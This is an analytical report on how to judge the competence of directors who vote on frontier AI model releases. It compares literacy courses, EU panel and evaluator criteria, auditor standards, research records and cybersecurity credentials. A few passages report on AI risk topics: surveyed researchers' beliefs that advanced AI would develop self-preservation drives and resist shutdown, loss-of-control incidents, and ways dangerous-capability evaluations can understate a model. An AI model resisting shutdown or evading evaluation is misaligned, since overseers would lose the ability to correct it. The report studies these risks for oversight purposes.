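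Velasco and colleagues conclude that evidence is missing, which doesn't show that the courses fail. Their brief mainly describes the original duty, which required a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, although weaker wording had taken effect four weeks before publication. Programs can satisfy the new wording much more easily because it requires less, but whether people learn anything useful is as uncertain as before. Velasco and colleagues therefore advise against certifying AI literacy until someone has developed a validated measure, since a certificate issued now would give untested courses "the look of rigour". The argument applies at least as strongly to a credential for directors, whose competence is harder to measure.

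The closest trial evidence on compulsory awareness training comes from computer security. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, they sent ten waves of simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and recorded who fell for them. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did not do significantly better than those who had taken it longer ago.

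The researchers also tested training that appears right after an employee clicks on a bad link. They randomly assigned employees to different versions of this training or to none. The trained groups failed later simulations only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Most people spent very little time on the training page. This result is stronger than the one for the annual course because employees were assigned at random, while the annual course comparison relied on when people happened to take it.

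Directors would normally take more time and care over a vote on a model release than people take when they click on an email. Directors who spend days in a seminar with a good teacher would probably also pay more attention to their training than a nurse who wants to close a pop-up and get back to work. So the experiment doesn't show that board training is useless, but it does show how little a completion record may reveal about later behaviour, even when the behaviour is simple and the training covers it directly. Ho and colleagues could find this out because they had thousands of employees and a clear definition of failure. A developer with perhaps ten directors could still give them an old risk report with a known flaw before the training, and a different one some months afterwards, and see whether they find the flaw each time.

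## How do regulators and AI developers define expertise in severe AI risk?

The AI Act does not address directors, but regulators and standards bodies have decided who is expert enough to advise authorities on dangerous models, test those models, and audit the companies that make them. Most of their definitions rely on a person's record, and only the rules for auditors require anyone to observe the person working.

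### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the EU's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. Its members can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk, advise on which models the strictest rules should cover, and help develop evaluations. The first 60 members were appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

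The conditions for applicants are in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Applicants needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They also had to substantiate their expertise in at least one of eight areas:

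- evaluating what general-purpose models can do, what they tend to do and what effects they have
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards and risk-management practices
- risks from misuse and deployment, including weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control
- cyber offence
- developers' own security, including the theft of models
- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour and self-replication
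- measuring the computing power used to train models

This list covers far more of the invented risk report than the director courses do. But candidates need expertise in only one area, so an expert in measuring computing power could join the panel without being able to tell whether the testers of a biological-weapons evaluation gave up too early. That is sensible for a panel of 60, because the Commission can choose a lead expert and two contributors with the right knowledge for each task. A board can't divide a release decision this way if every director has a vote.

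The panel comes closest to a board's position when it considers a formal alert about a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the members for an alert. Many of them will be voting outside their own specialty and will have to judge colleagues' evidence, much as directors do. The application gave the Commission little information about whether candidates could do this. Candidates sent a statement of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests, and the Commission could ask for publications. The selection criteria include an ability to work "diligently, accurately and objectively", which is hard to judge from a CV.

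The independence rule bars anyone who is employed by an AI provider, or has a contract with one, when they apply or during their two-year term. Former employees are eligible, and the European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. If applied literally to a developer's board, the rule would probably exclude every director, since a paid board seat is a tie to the provider. The declaration of interests would be easier to apply to directors. Applicants disclose jobs, consulting and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

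Most members work in academia, and several, including Samwald and Bengio, helped to draft the EU code. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models. Membership is an imperfect sign of competence because the Commission also had to balance nationality and gender. People who met every criterion but didn't get a seat go on a reserve list.

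### The people who test models

The EU code sets a standard for the teams that run a developer's model evaluations. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk it is testing for. The code gives three indicative qualifications, and any one of them will do:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
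- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience in a neighbouring one if the field is too new

The last option would include a biosecurity official who has never published a paper. But all three must be relevant to the specific risk. Being qualified to test for biological weapons doesn't qualify someone to test for loss of control, and a director with the same background would be just as specialised.

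The code requires independent external evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in conducting evaluations. It doesn't require a particular degree or number of years of experience. External evaluators must also protect their own systems, agree to keep commercial information confidential, and be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The drafters evidently expected a shortage of qualified evaluators. If a developer searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without them. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must then take into account that the lack of external evaluation may add uncertainty.

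The code's measures on responsibility and resources contain no comparable standard for directors. The management body must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with responsibility for systemic risk, and those resources include "access to information and knowledge". A board's risk committee has such responsibility, so its members should be able to get the knowledge they need, but the code doesn't require them to have any already. Developers must also take steps to ensure that responsible people, presumably including directors, take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The code's examples of success are mostly about the organisation, such as staff who feel comfortable raising concerns and reporting channels that people use, even though the phrase suggests individual judgment.

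The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have given directors more help than the later version. Under its proposed performance indicators, directors overseeing risk would have received at least everything the company documented for the regulators. At larger companies, an internal audit team would have reported directly to them. Like the later version, the draft set no knowledge requirement for directors.

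### Auditors of AI management systems

Some companies pay an outside body to certify their AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which they govern AI. ISO/IEC 42006, which the standards organisation ISO (2025) published with its sister body IEC, sets rules for the certifiers. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules on competence. Each auditor needs:

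- a university education or equivalent professional training
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years
- continuing professional development

A data protection officer who had spent a year on AI projects could meet most of the requirements. The technical topics include bias, data quality and impact assessment, and the competence rules don't mention weapons or loss of control. An auditor with these qualifications might therefore be no better prepared for the invented risk report than an AIGP holder. The way the standard divides competence between people is more useful for thinking about boards.

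ISO and IEC accept that one person may not have every competence an audit needs. Each auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, but knowledge of the particular technology under audit can be spread across the team. A standard for boards could similarly require some knowledge of every director and more specialized knowledge of only one or two.

The rules also require whoever reviews the audit report to meet the same criteria as the auditors. If somebody else did the review, the person who decides whether to grant the certification can have more general knowledge, but must still understand the standard and have demonstrated the ability to evaluate audit results.

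When a certifier takes on a new auditor, a competent evaluator must observe the auditor conducting an audit, under the general rules for certification bodies on which ISO/IEC 42006 builds. The certifier later combines on-site evaluation with reviews of the auditor's reports and feedback from clients or the market. These checks provide much better evidence of competence than a CV, although an auditor can perform better than usual while being observed.

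### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government wants to build a profession of AI assurance, which covers measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a sector with about 12,500 workers and no agreement on what they should know. Certifications existed at the time, but their quality was hard to establish, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

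The government considered certifying people, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It thought certifying or registering people had the most potential in the near term, but that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and only then work towards certification or registration, possibly starting with auditors. The government also worried that certifying processes might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. An exam on how to weigh catastrophic risk could easily give the same false impression.

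The consortium formed in June 2026 under BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. In its first year, the consortium is to produce the skills framework, the code of ethics and a registration process. It will also recommend whether the profession should have certification, registration or both.

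At the end of November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a summary for the trade association techUK, described delivery of the government's plan as "well underway", with the consortium still working on the profession. The UK was therefore still preparing for a certification fifteen months after the plan appeared. The first-year work should be due around the middle of 2027. It concerns people who do assurance rather than directors, but it could help a board decide whose assurance to believe.

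### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Developers have used broader criteria for their own oversight bodies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors. When Anthropic introduced the first five trustees in 2023, it said its board had spent a year looking for thoughtful people of strong character who deeply understood AI's risks, benefits and likely course. Trustees could not have a financial stake in the company. Only one of the five, Paul Christiano, was known mainly for AI safety research. The others led a policy research institute, two global health organisations and a group of charities. The membership has since changed.

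Two of Anthropic's criteria for trustees, thoughtfulness and strong character, are closer to judgment and independent challenge than anything in the official definitions. But Anthropic didn't publish a threshold or scoring method for them, so an outsider can't check whether a trustee met the criteria or a rejected candidate fell short.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members when it became an independent board committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, the chair, is a machine-learning professor who has studied how attackers get around models' safeguards. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony. Christiano, the former government evaluator, joined later.

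If a board can spread competence among its members, a mixture like this is a plausible way to do it. The members' careers are some evidence of who might spot a weak test or a security hole, but much weaker evidence of who would vote to delay a profitable release. Christiano has served on both companies' oversight bodies, perhaps because the companies value the same things or because very few people have his background.

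### Does evaluation experience make a better director?

The best argument for requiring evaluation experience is that evaluators have seen tests go wrong. A former evaluator on the board in the invented case would know several ways a dangerous model can score below the threshold. The testers may have used a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and counted its refusals as inability. A software bug may have cut some attempts short. Or the testers may have had only a week, when the EU code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the code, testers should also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so a former evaluator could ask which attackers the team had in mind and what tools those attackers would have.

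Experience matters more for judging the answers than for asking these questions, which any director could read off a list. Managers might reply that the team used "state-of-the-art" methods, and someone who has run such tests is more likely to notice that this leaves out how long anyone tried.

But evaluators usually report a result and let other people decide what to do about it. Their work rewards being cautious about conclusions and seeking more data, but directors can't keep waiting for more. Someone can spend years measuring biological capabilities and learn little about how to weigh a moderate risk against the claim that refusing would protect hardly anyone.

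External evaluators have some experience of commercial pressure, because they often depend on the developer for access to the model and may worry about being invited back. An evaluator who reported an unwelcome result anyway has shown some independence in challenging a developer. A nominating committee could therefore learn more by asking a candidate about such an occasion than by counting years of experience. However, the details will often be confidential, and the committee will be relying on the candidate's own account.

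Requiring every director to have been an evaluator would also draw on a scarce group, since an evaluator who joins a developer's board can no longer serve that company as an independent external evaluator. There appears to be no published comparison of boards with and without former evaluators, so the argument for the requirement rests on what evaluators plausibly learn from their work. That is enough reason to want one former evaluator on a risk committee, but not to exclude everyone else from the board.

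### Which criteria suit a board seat?

| Criterion | Who must meet it now | Use for directors |
|---|---|---|
| PhD, publications or scientific impact | Panel members; one route for evaluation teams | Fits researchers and advisers; a poor condition for a board seat |
| Expertise in one area of AI risk | Panel members | Useful for some directors if others cover different areas |
| Experience of running evaluations | External evaluators | Useful for at least one director |
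| No job or contract with an AI provider | Panel members | Unworkable as written; a public declaration of interests would transfer |
| Protecting confidential information | Panel members and external evaluators | Suits every director |
| Observed practice and continuing training | Auditors | Suits every director, with an observer who understands boards |
| Ability to evaluate a reviewer's findings | People who decide on certification | Suits every director |
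| Thoughtfulness and strong character | Anthropic's first trustees | Suits every director, but needs a test |

Research credentials are a poor guide to a director's competence because researchers earn them by producing new knowledge, while a director mostly has to use knowledge that other people produced. A machine-learning publication record may still have some indirect value.

The rule for people who decide on certification is the closest match to a director's job. They must be able to evaluate what the auditors found, but they don't need to be able to do the audit. By this standard, a frontier developer's director without a technical career could vote competently on a release after a qualified, independent person had reviewed the risk report. In the hypothetical case, the outside reviewers haven't finished, so directors who can't assess the evaluations themselves would have a strong reason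 to postpone the vote. They would have to defend the delay to managers who expect a competitor's model within weeks.

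## Does a machine learning research record show competence in risk oversight?

The main reason to want a machine learning researcher on the board is that a director who can assess the evaluations personally depends less on the outside reviewers. In the invented release decision, a researcher could read the transcripts and the experimental setup instead of the managers' summary, and might notice that the testers tried each task only a few times. A researcher would also be harder to mislead. If managers said that a tougher test was technically impossible, most directors would have to take their word for it, but a researcher might have run such a test before. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, describes them as "well placed to highlight new risks" because they are closer to the technology.

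A research record is also easy to check, because the papers are mostly public and a nominating committee can ask an independent specialist how good they are.

### Expert leaders in other fields

Amanda Goodall's research offers some support for choosing leaders who are experts in their organisation's core work. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), she identified the chief executives of the 100 top-rated US hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Hospitals led by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer care, physicians ran 33 of the top 50 hospitals and 18 of the next 50. The number of beds did not explain the difference.

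Whether the chief executive was a physician accounted for only 9% of the variation in cancer scores, however, and Goodall does not claim that the physicians caused the better results. The best hospitals may be more likely to hire physicians as chief executives. The index also draws on hospitals' reputations among physicians, who may favor hospitals run by other physicians.

The research on universities has a stronger design because it follows institutions over time. Times Higher Education's *Captains of the academic enterprise* describes how Goodall tracked 55 British research universities through the national research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001. Universities whose heads had more lifetime citations (references to their work by other researchers) went on to perform better, according to VoxEU's *Do we need highly cited departmental chairs*. That column also presents a study of economics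 department chairs at 58 US universities over 15 years. When a new chair's citations were one standard deviation higher, the department's research output later rose by half a standard deviation. However, a university that is about to improve may find it easier to recruit a distinguished scholar.

The leaders Goodall studied ran their organisations, whereas a director supervises the people who do. A frontier developer's core work is building capable models, so if Goodall's findings carry over, a company led by a distinguished researcher should build better models but would not necessarily make safer decisions about releasing them. The hospital study comes closest to measuring safety, because the index it uses includes deaths within 30 days of admission.

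Research on boards is less encouraging. In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik studied local US banks and counted directors as experts if their main career had been in banking. IESE (2016), the business school where Almandoz works, reports that the study covered more than 1,300 banks over 17 years and found that banks were more likely to fail when such experts dominated the board. Almandoz and Tilcsik expected the harm to be greatest where decisions were most uncertain, for example because a bank was growing fast or its markets were hard to predict. Frontier developers face largely similar conditions.

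This evidence is also observational, and banks that were already taking more risks may have recruited more bankers. It concerns the proportion of experts on a board, not whether a board should have any. According to IESE, a bank probably needs at least a couple of experienced bankers among its directors. By analogy, a frontier developer would want one or two machine learning researchers on its board, but not a majority.

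### What machine learning researchers know about catastrophic risk

A person can have a distinguished career in machine learning without studying how AI might cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety concepts and their opinions. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. To qualify, respondents needed only one peer-reviewed paper or a year's postgraduate experience in a machine learning job.

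One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. It is a common reason for worrying about loss of control. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, was unknown or known only by name to 58%. The same was true of the alignment problem, or how to prevent misalignment, for 33%.

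These questions partly measure knowledge of jargon. About 43% of respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory. Since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, some respondents evidently accepted the main idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. A director could likewise ask a good question about shutdown without knowing the technical terms.

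Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving one, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected future systems to have self-preservation drives, wanted more caution and knew more of the safety concepts. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

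Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed whichever text they read.

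In a newer and much larger survey, few researchers named catastrophe as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in mid-2024, from researchers who had published AI papers. Asked what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and about 11% malicious use. This is compatible with Field's finding that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because a person can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else. But a nominating committee can't assume that an accomplished researcher has spent much time on the risks in the report.

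### Building models and overseeing their release

Machine learning papers often report a system's average performance. In a release decision, an exception, such as a single attempt that got past the safeguards, may matter more. Estimating the chance of an accident also requires assumptions about criminals, security staff and emergency services, and machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of these groups.

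Even experts' predictions about their own field can be badly wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the questions. A director who similarly underestimated how soon a dangerous capability would arrive could approve safeguards that were adequate for only a few months.

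A researcher may have little experience of running an organisation. A professor with ten students can know what each of them is doing, but a director has to rely on what managers report and on the people assigned to check it. Someone who has never worked with such a system may look for the flaw in an experiment and miss that the person who approved it had a bonus that depended on the release.

Researchers criticise each other's work as part of their job, which should help them challenge managers. But a peer reviewer is often anonymous and, like an evaluator, leaves the decision to someone else. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, some directors with highly specialised expertise, for example in AI, become passive on subjects outside it unless invited to speak. If the other directors take an expert's silence for approval, appointing that expert could do more harm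 than leaving the seat empty.

### Past employers and shares

The researchers who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. A former employee may know which safety tests a team tends to rush, but may also be friends with the people who run them.

Researchers' opinions also vary with their employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants said that believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the developers, and that the developers have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. Others said that academics who discuss such scenarios risk their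 funding or reputation. The sample was small and not random (the interviewers had invited 182 people), but the interviews suggest that a candidate's employer may indicate their opinions as much as their ability.

Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. A former employee who still holds shares in the developer may gain from a quick release, and one with shares in a competitor may gain from a delay. O'Donovan and colleagues argue for scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, but not the one created by friendships. A publication list doesn't show shareholdings or friendships, so a committee would still need a declaration of interests like the one the EU's panel members make.

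### More papers from every author

Papers have become much easier to produce, so a long list of them is now weaker evidence of the writer's competence. Researchers in many fields post their papers on arXiv, a public server, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. These totals include physics, mathematics and other subjects, but Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

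AI tools are part of the reason a machine learning research record may not show competence in risk oversight. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI agents now run complete research workflows, from generating ideas to carrying out experiments and writing the paper. CERN Courier reported in July 2026 that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension from arXiv.

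On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The limit won't make a long publication list as informative as it used to be. Each person can still submit 24 papers a year, and the physics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

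A count of papers doesn't show how well someone chose research questions or judged results, which are the parts of research most useful to a director. More papers don't necessarily mean worse research. Avasthi, who opposes the cap, argues that work done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

### Which parts of a record to use

| Indicator | What it can show | Main weakness |
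|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | Some activity in research | AI and co-authors may have done much of the work |
| Citations | Other researchers found the work useful | Popular topics attract more of them, whether or not they concern safety |
| Safety-specific work | Knowledge of particular risks and tests | Says little about running or challenging an organisation |
| Demonstrated error-finding | Ability to spot a flaw in someone else's evidence | Much of it happens in private |

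Citations are a better indicator than the number of papers. In the study of economics departments, a new chair's citations predicted later performance, but the chair's publication record did not, even when weighted for quality. Newer citations will probably have to count for less than those from before AI could write papers, because each additional paper adds citations to others.

Safety-specific work is more relevant than either, and organisers of expert studies already use it to choose participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the views of 272 experts, used two criteria: at least two years' work on AI risk, and at least three substantive works. Nearly all participants met the first, but 41 did not meet the second. A rule based only on publications would have excluded about 15% of the people the organisers considered expert, perhaps including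 some whose employers don't let them publish.

Finding errors is closest to what a director does with a risk report. A candidate might have published a failed replication, or shown that an evaluation underestimated a model. This evidence is harder to compare across candidates than a citation count, and AI can help write a critique as easily as a paper. So the committee should ask the candidate to explain the error in person, including why the original researchers missed it and how they replied. No published study appears to link any of the four indicators to how well directors oversee AI risk.

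If a candidate has published recent, well-regarded research, a company could reasonably excuse them from an exam on how machine learning works. Given Field's results, it should not excuse them from questions about catastrophic risk unless their research was on that subject. To assess risk management, the company would need evidence that the candidate had been responsible for something that could go seriously wrong. To assess independence and judgment, it could ask former colleagues to describe a time when the candidate opposed a popular project and to say whether the objection was a good one.

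## Do cybersecurity credentials predict how well people lead security?

Cybersecurity professionals have had formal credentials for more than twenty years, during which attackers have kept changing their methods. The field is therefore a good place to look for evidence on whether credentials can identify people who lead well when a technical risk changes quickly. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that employers often treat the best-known credentials as a proxy for technical knowledge and experience.

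### How people earn the credentials

ISC2, a nonprofit certification body, awards the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional). ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline* lists eight exam domains, from network security to software development. The largest, security and risk management, makes up only 16% of the exam. A computer picks each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. To be certified, candidates also need five years' work in at least two of the domains. According to the University of Arizona, an existing ISC2 credential holder must also endorse them. People who pass without the experience become associates and have six years to gain it.

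ISACA, which offers the AAIR, also offers the CISM (Certified Information Security Manager) to people who run security programs. Applicants need five years' experience of managing security, all within the ten years before they apply, according to ISACA's *How to get CISM certified*. Until November 2026, about a third of the exam covered building and running a security program, 30% managing incidents, 20% risk management and 17% governance, according to Infosec Institute's *CISM exam domains*. ISACA has since added material on security architecture and given more weight to strategy, according to *CISM 2026 Exam Update*, a summary by the training company Vinsys.

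The UK Cyber Security Council relies much less on exams. According to UK Government Security, its Royal Charter lets it award professional titles. *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants* (Salivio, 2026) lists four, of which Chartered is the highest. The Cyber Scheme, one of the bodies that assess applicants, explains the process in its *application guide*. Applicants describe situations they have faced, what they decided and what happened as a result, and the guide advises them to write "I" rather than "we". They also name referees, and are then interviewed for about an hour by someone who holds the title they want or a higher one. Only security testers must also pass an exam.

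| | CISSP | CISM | Chartered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Five years in two or more domains; a degree or another credential can replace one | Five years managing security | Practical knowledge of several specialisms, with recognised expertise in one |
| Main test | 100 to 150 questions in three hours | 150 questions | Written evidence and an interview |
| Ethics code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To keep it | Continuing education | 120 hours of education over three years, at least 20 each year | Reassessment every three years |

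The evidence candidates give for the Chartered title comes closest to what a board would want to know about a director. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard for Professional Competence & Commitment* (2023) lists examples such as leading a security team through a major incident, challenging poor practice in others, and recognising the limits of one's own expertise.

But applicants choose their own examples, and someone who handled one incident well and four badly will write about the good one. The council also accepts that an applicant can be weak in one area and still meet the standard. That is reasonable for a profession with many kinds of job, but in a director's qualification it could hide an important weakness. Someone with excellent technical understanding could qualify despite never contradicting a chief executive.

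Reassessment for the Chartered title is stricter than the renewal rules for most of the AI certificates. Holders submit an updated CV, references, and evidence of their training and competence. The council removes people from the register if they don't meet the standard or if they breach its code of ethics.

Exam writers also have to keep up with the threats. ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023) explains that ISC2 revises the exam every three years after a job task analysis, in which its members compare the content with what security professionals do. The current outline dates from April 2024, and ISC2's *CISSP* gives 15 April 2027 as the start date for the next. ISC2 can also change the content between revisions, and has since added AI questions to all its exams. A job task analysis would be harder to do for directors of frontier developers, because there are very few of them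 to study and probably even fewer who have ever refused a release.

### Knowledge, hiring and pay

These credentials are most convincing as evidence of knowledge. Passing the CISSP exam shows that a person had a broad grasp of security at the time, and the experience requirement makes it unlikely that they have only read about it. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the CISSP under an international standard for certifying people, which gives some assurance that ISC2 runs the certification properly but doesn't show that holders are better at their jobs.

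Credentials help people get hired. David Gadd, a recruiter quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*, says companies increasingly use certifications as a barrier to entry because they have so many applicants. Large companies often sort applications with software that looks for keywords, including the names of certifications.

Employers don't always choose certification requirements carefully. BestColleges' *What Cybersecurity Students Will Need to Navigate a Chaotic Job Market* describes an ISC2 report that found 38% of hiring managers required ISACA's auditor certification even for entry-level jobs, although few beginners could realistically obtain it. Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) reported that many managers saw no value in a long string of credentials. So employers'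 demand for a certification is weak evidence that it identifies capable people.

Pay is also difficult to interpret, because certified people may earn more for their experience rather than their credential. Most CISSP holders have at least four or five years' experience, which would probably have raised their pay anyway. A useful comparison would need people with the same experience and similar jobs, some with the credential and some without. The UK Cyber Security Council claims only that registration "may increase the individual's earning potential".

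### Job performance and breaches

There is much less evidence about how well certified people do their jobs. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a survey of more than 570 senior security leaders and executives by Immersive Labs, a company that sells cybersecurity exercises. Almost all their organisations encouraged certifications, but only 32% called them effective at mitigating threats. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured performance, and Immersive Labs sells an alternative to certificates. Still, it suggests many employers encourage credentials without expecting them to stop attacks.

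No published study appears to isolate the effect of a security chief's CISSP or CISM on how well that person leads or how often the company suffers a breach. Researchers would struggle to assemble the data. Board Cybersecurity, a site that tracks company filings, examined 2,710 annual reports with the cybersecurity section that US regulators now require, and only 41% specifically mentioned a chief security officer or chief information security officer. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that S&P 100 companies also differ in how much they disclose.

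The closest available studies compare breaches with the technology experience of executives and directors. The largest, Frank's doctoral dissertation *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In its simplest analysis, most of the arrangements that ought to help, such as specialised committees and directors with relevant backgrounds, were associated with more breaches.

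The experts probably did not cause the breaches. Frank's explanation is that companies often appoint experts to their boards after an attack. Frank therefore also ran an analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, such as being in an industry that criminals often target. In that analysis, companies with cybersecurity committees had significantly fewer breaches.

This result is more encouraging, but the committees may not be responsible for all of it. Frank's data contain about one breach for every 65 company-years, so a company that has just had a breach will probably not have another the next year, whatever it does. A committee set up after a breach will therefore look effective even if it makes no difference.

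Two other studies found better results for people with technology experience. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) examined whether Fortune 500 chief executives had worked in IT and whether boards shared directors with technology companies, using data from 2009 to 2018. Both were associated with a lower risk of a breach in the larger companies, compared with the smaller ones. Even the smaller ones were among the biggest companies in the United States, so the result may not carry over to a developer with a few thousand employees.

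*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that, from 2005 to 2017, companies had fewer reported breaches if their chief executive had IT expertise or their top management team included a chief information officer. Finance chiefs with IT expertise were also "less likely to report" a breach. These findings are hard to interpret because fewer reports could mean that security was better, that nobody noticed the attacks, or that the company decided it didn't have to disclose them. A very good security chief might even make a company look worse for a while by finding intruders the previous chief had missed.

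A master's thesis by Meeuwisse links both cybersecurity committees and directors with a cybersecurity background to fewer breaches, which conflicts with Frank's simplest analysis. Since the findings differ even on the direction of the effect, a nominating committee shouldn't put much weight on any one of them. These studies also all measured careers or committees, so a CISSP holder and an uncertified person with the same job history could count equally as experts.

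### What directors with security experience do differently

The most useful evidence about directors comes from interviews. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance interviewed 20 directors, 11 executives and seven consultants about how boards oversee cybersecurity. Five of the directors had been responsible for managing security.

All five expert directors thought expertise substantially affected the questions a director asks, and so did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers could classify. Only three of 13 non-expert directors agreed. Many of the non-experts thought general business experience and a willingness to ask questions were enough, and one said directors were there to provide judgment rather than expertise.

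According to the experts, non-expert directors tend to ask "How are we doing?" or whether an attack in the news could happen to them. Some use lists of questions from professional bodies such as NACD. The difficulty is in judging whether the answer is adequate and deciding what to ask next. One board had even been given its list by the security chief who would be answering the questions. A board in that position is following good practice on paper, but the person it is supposed to supervise has chosen what it asks.

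One case from the interviews resembles the hypothetical release decision. A director who had worked in security suggested an independent review. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director answered, in effect, that nobody could know without looking. The company's security chief later admitted that the review would not have happened otherwise and called the intervention one of the better things that had happened to the team. A director of a frontier developer might need to insist just as firmly on waiting for the outside reviewers, without being able to say in advance what they would find.

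Lowry and colleagues also asked another 33 security chiefs what share of their peers slant what they tell the board to make themselves or their bosses look good. The median estimate was 40%. If managers at AI developers behave similarly, a director who can't recognise a flattering risk report is at a serious disadvantage. The researchers suggest in *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that cybersecurity oversight is a way to study similar problems in AI.

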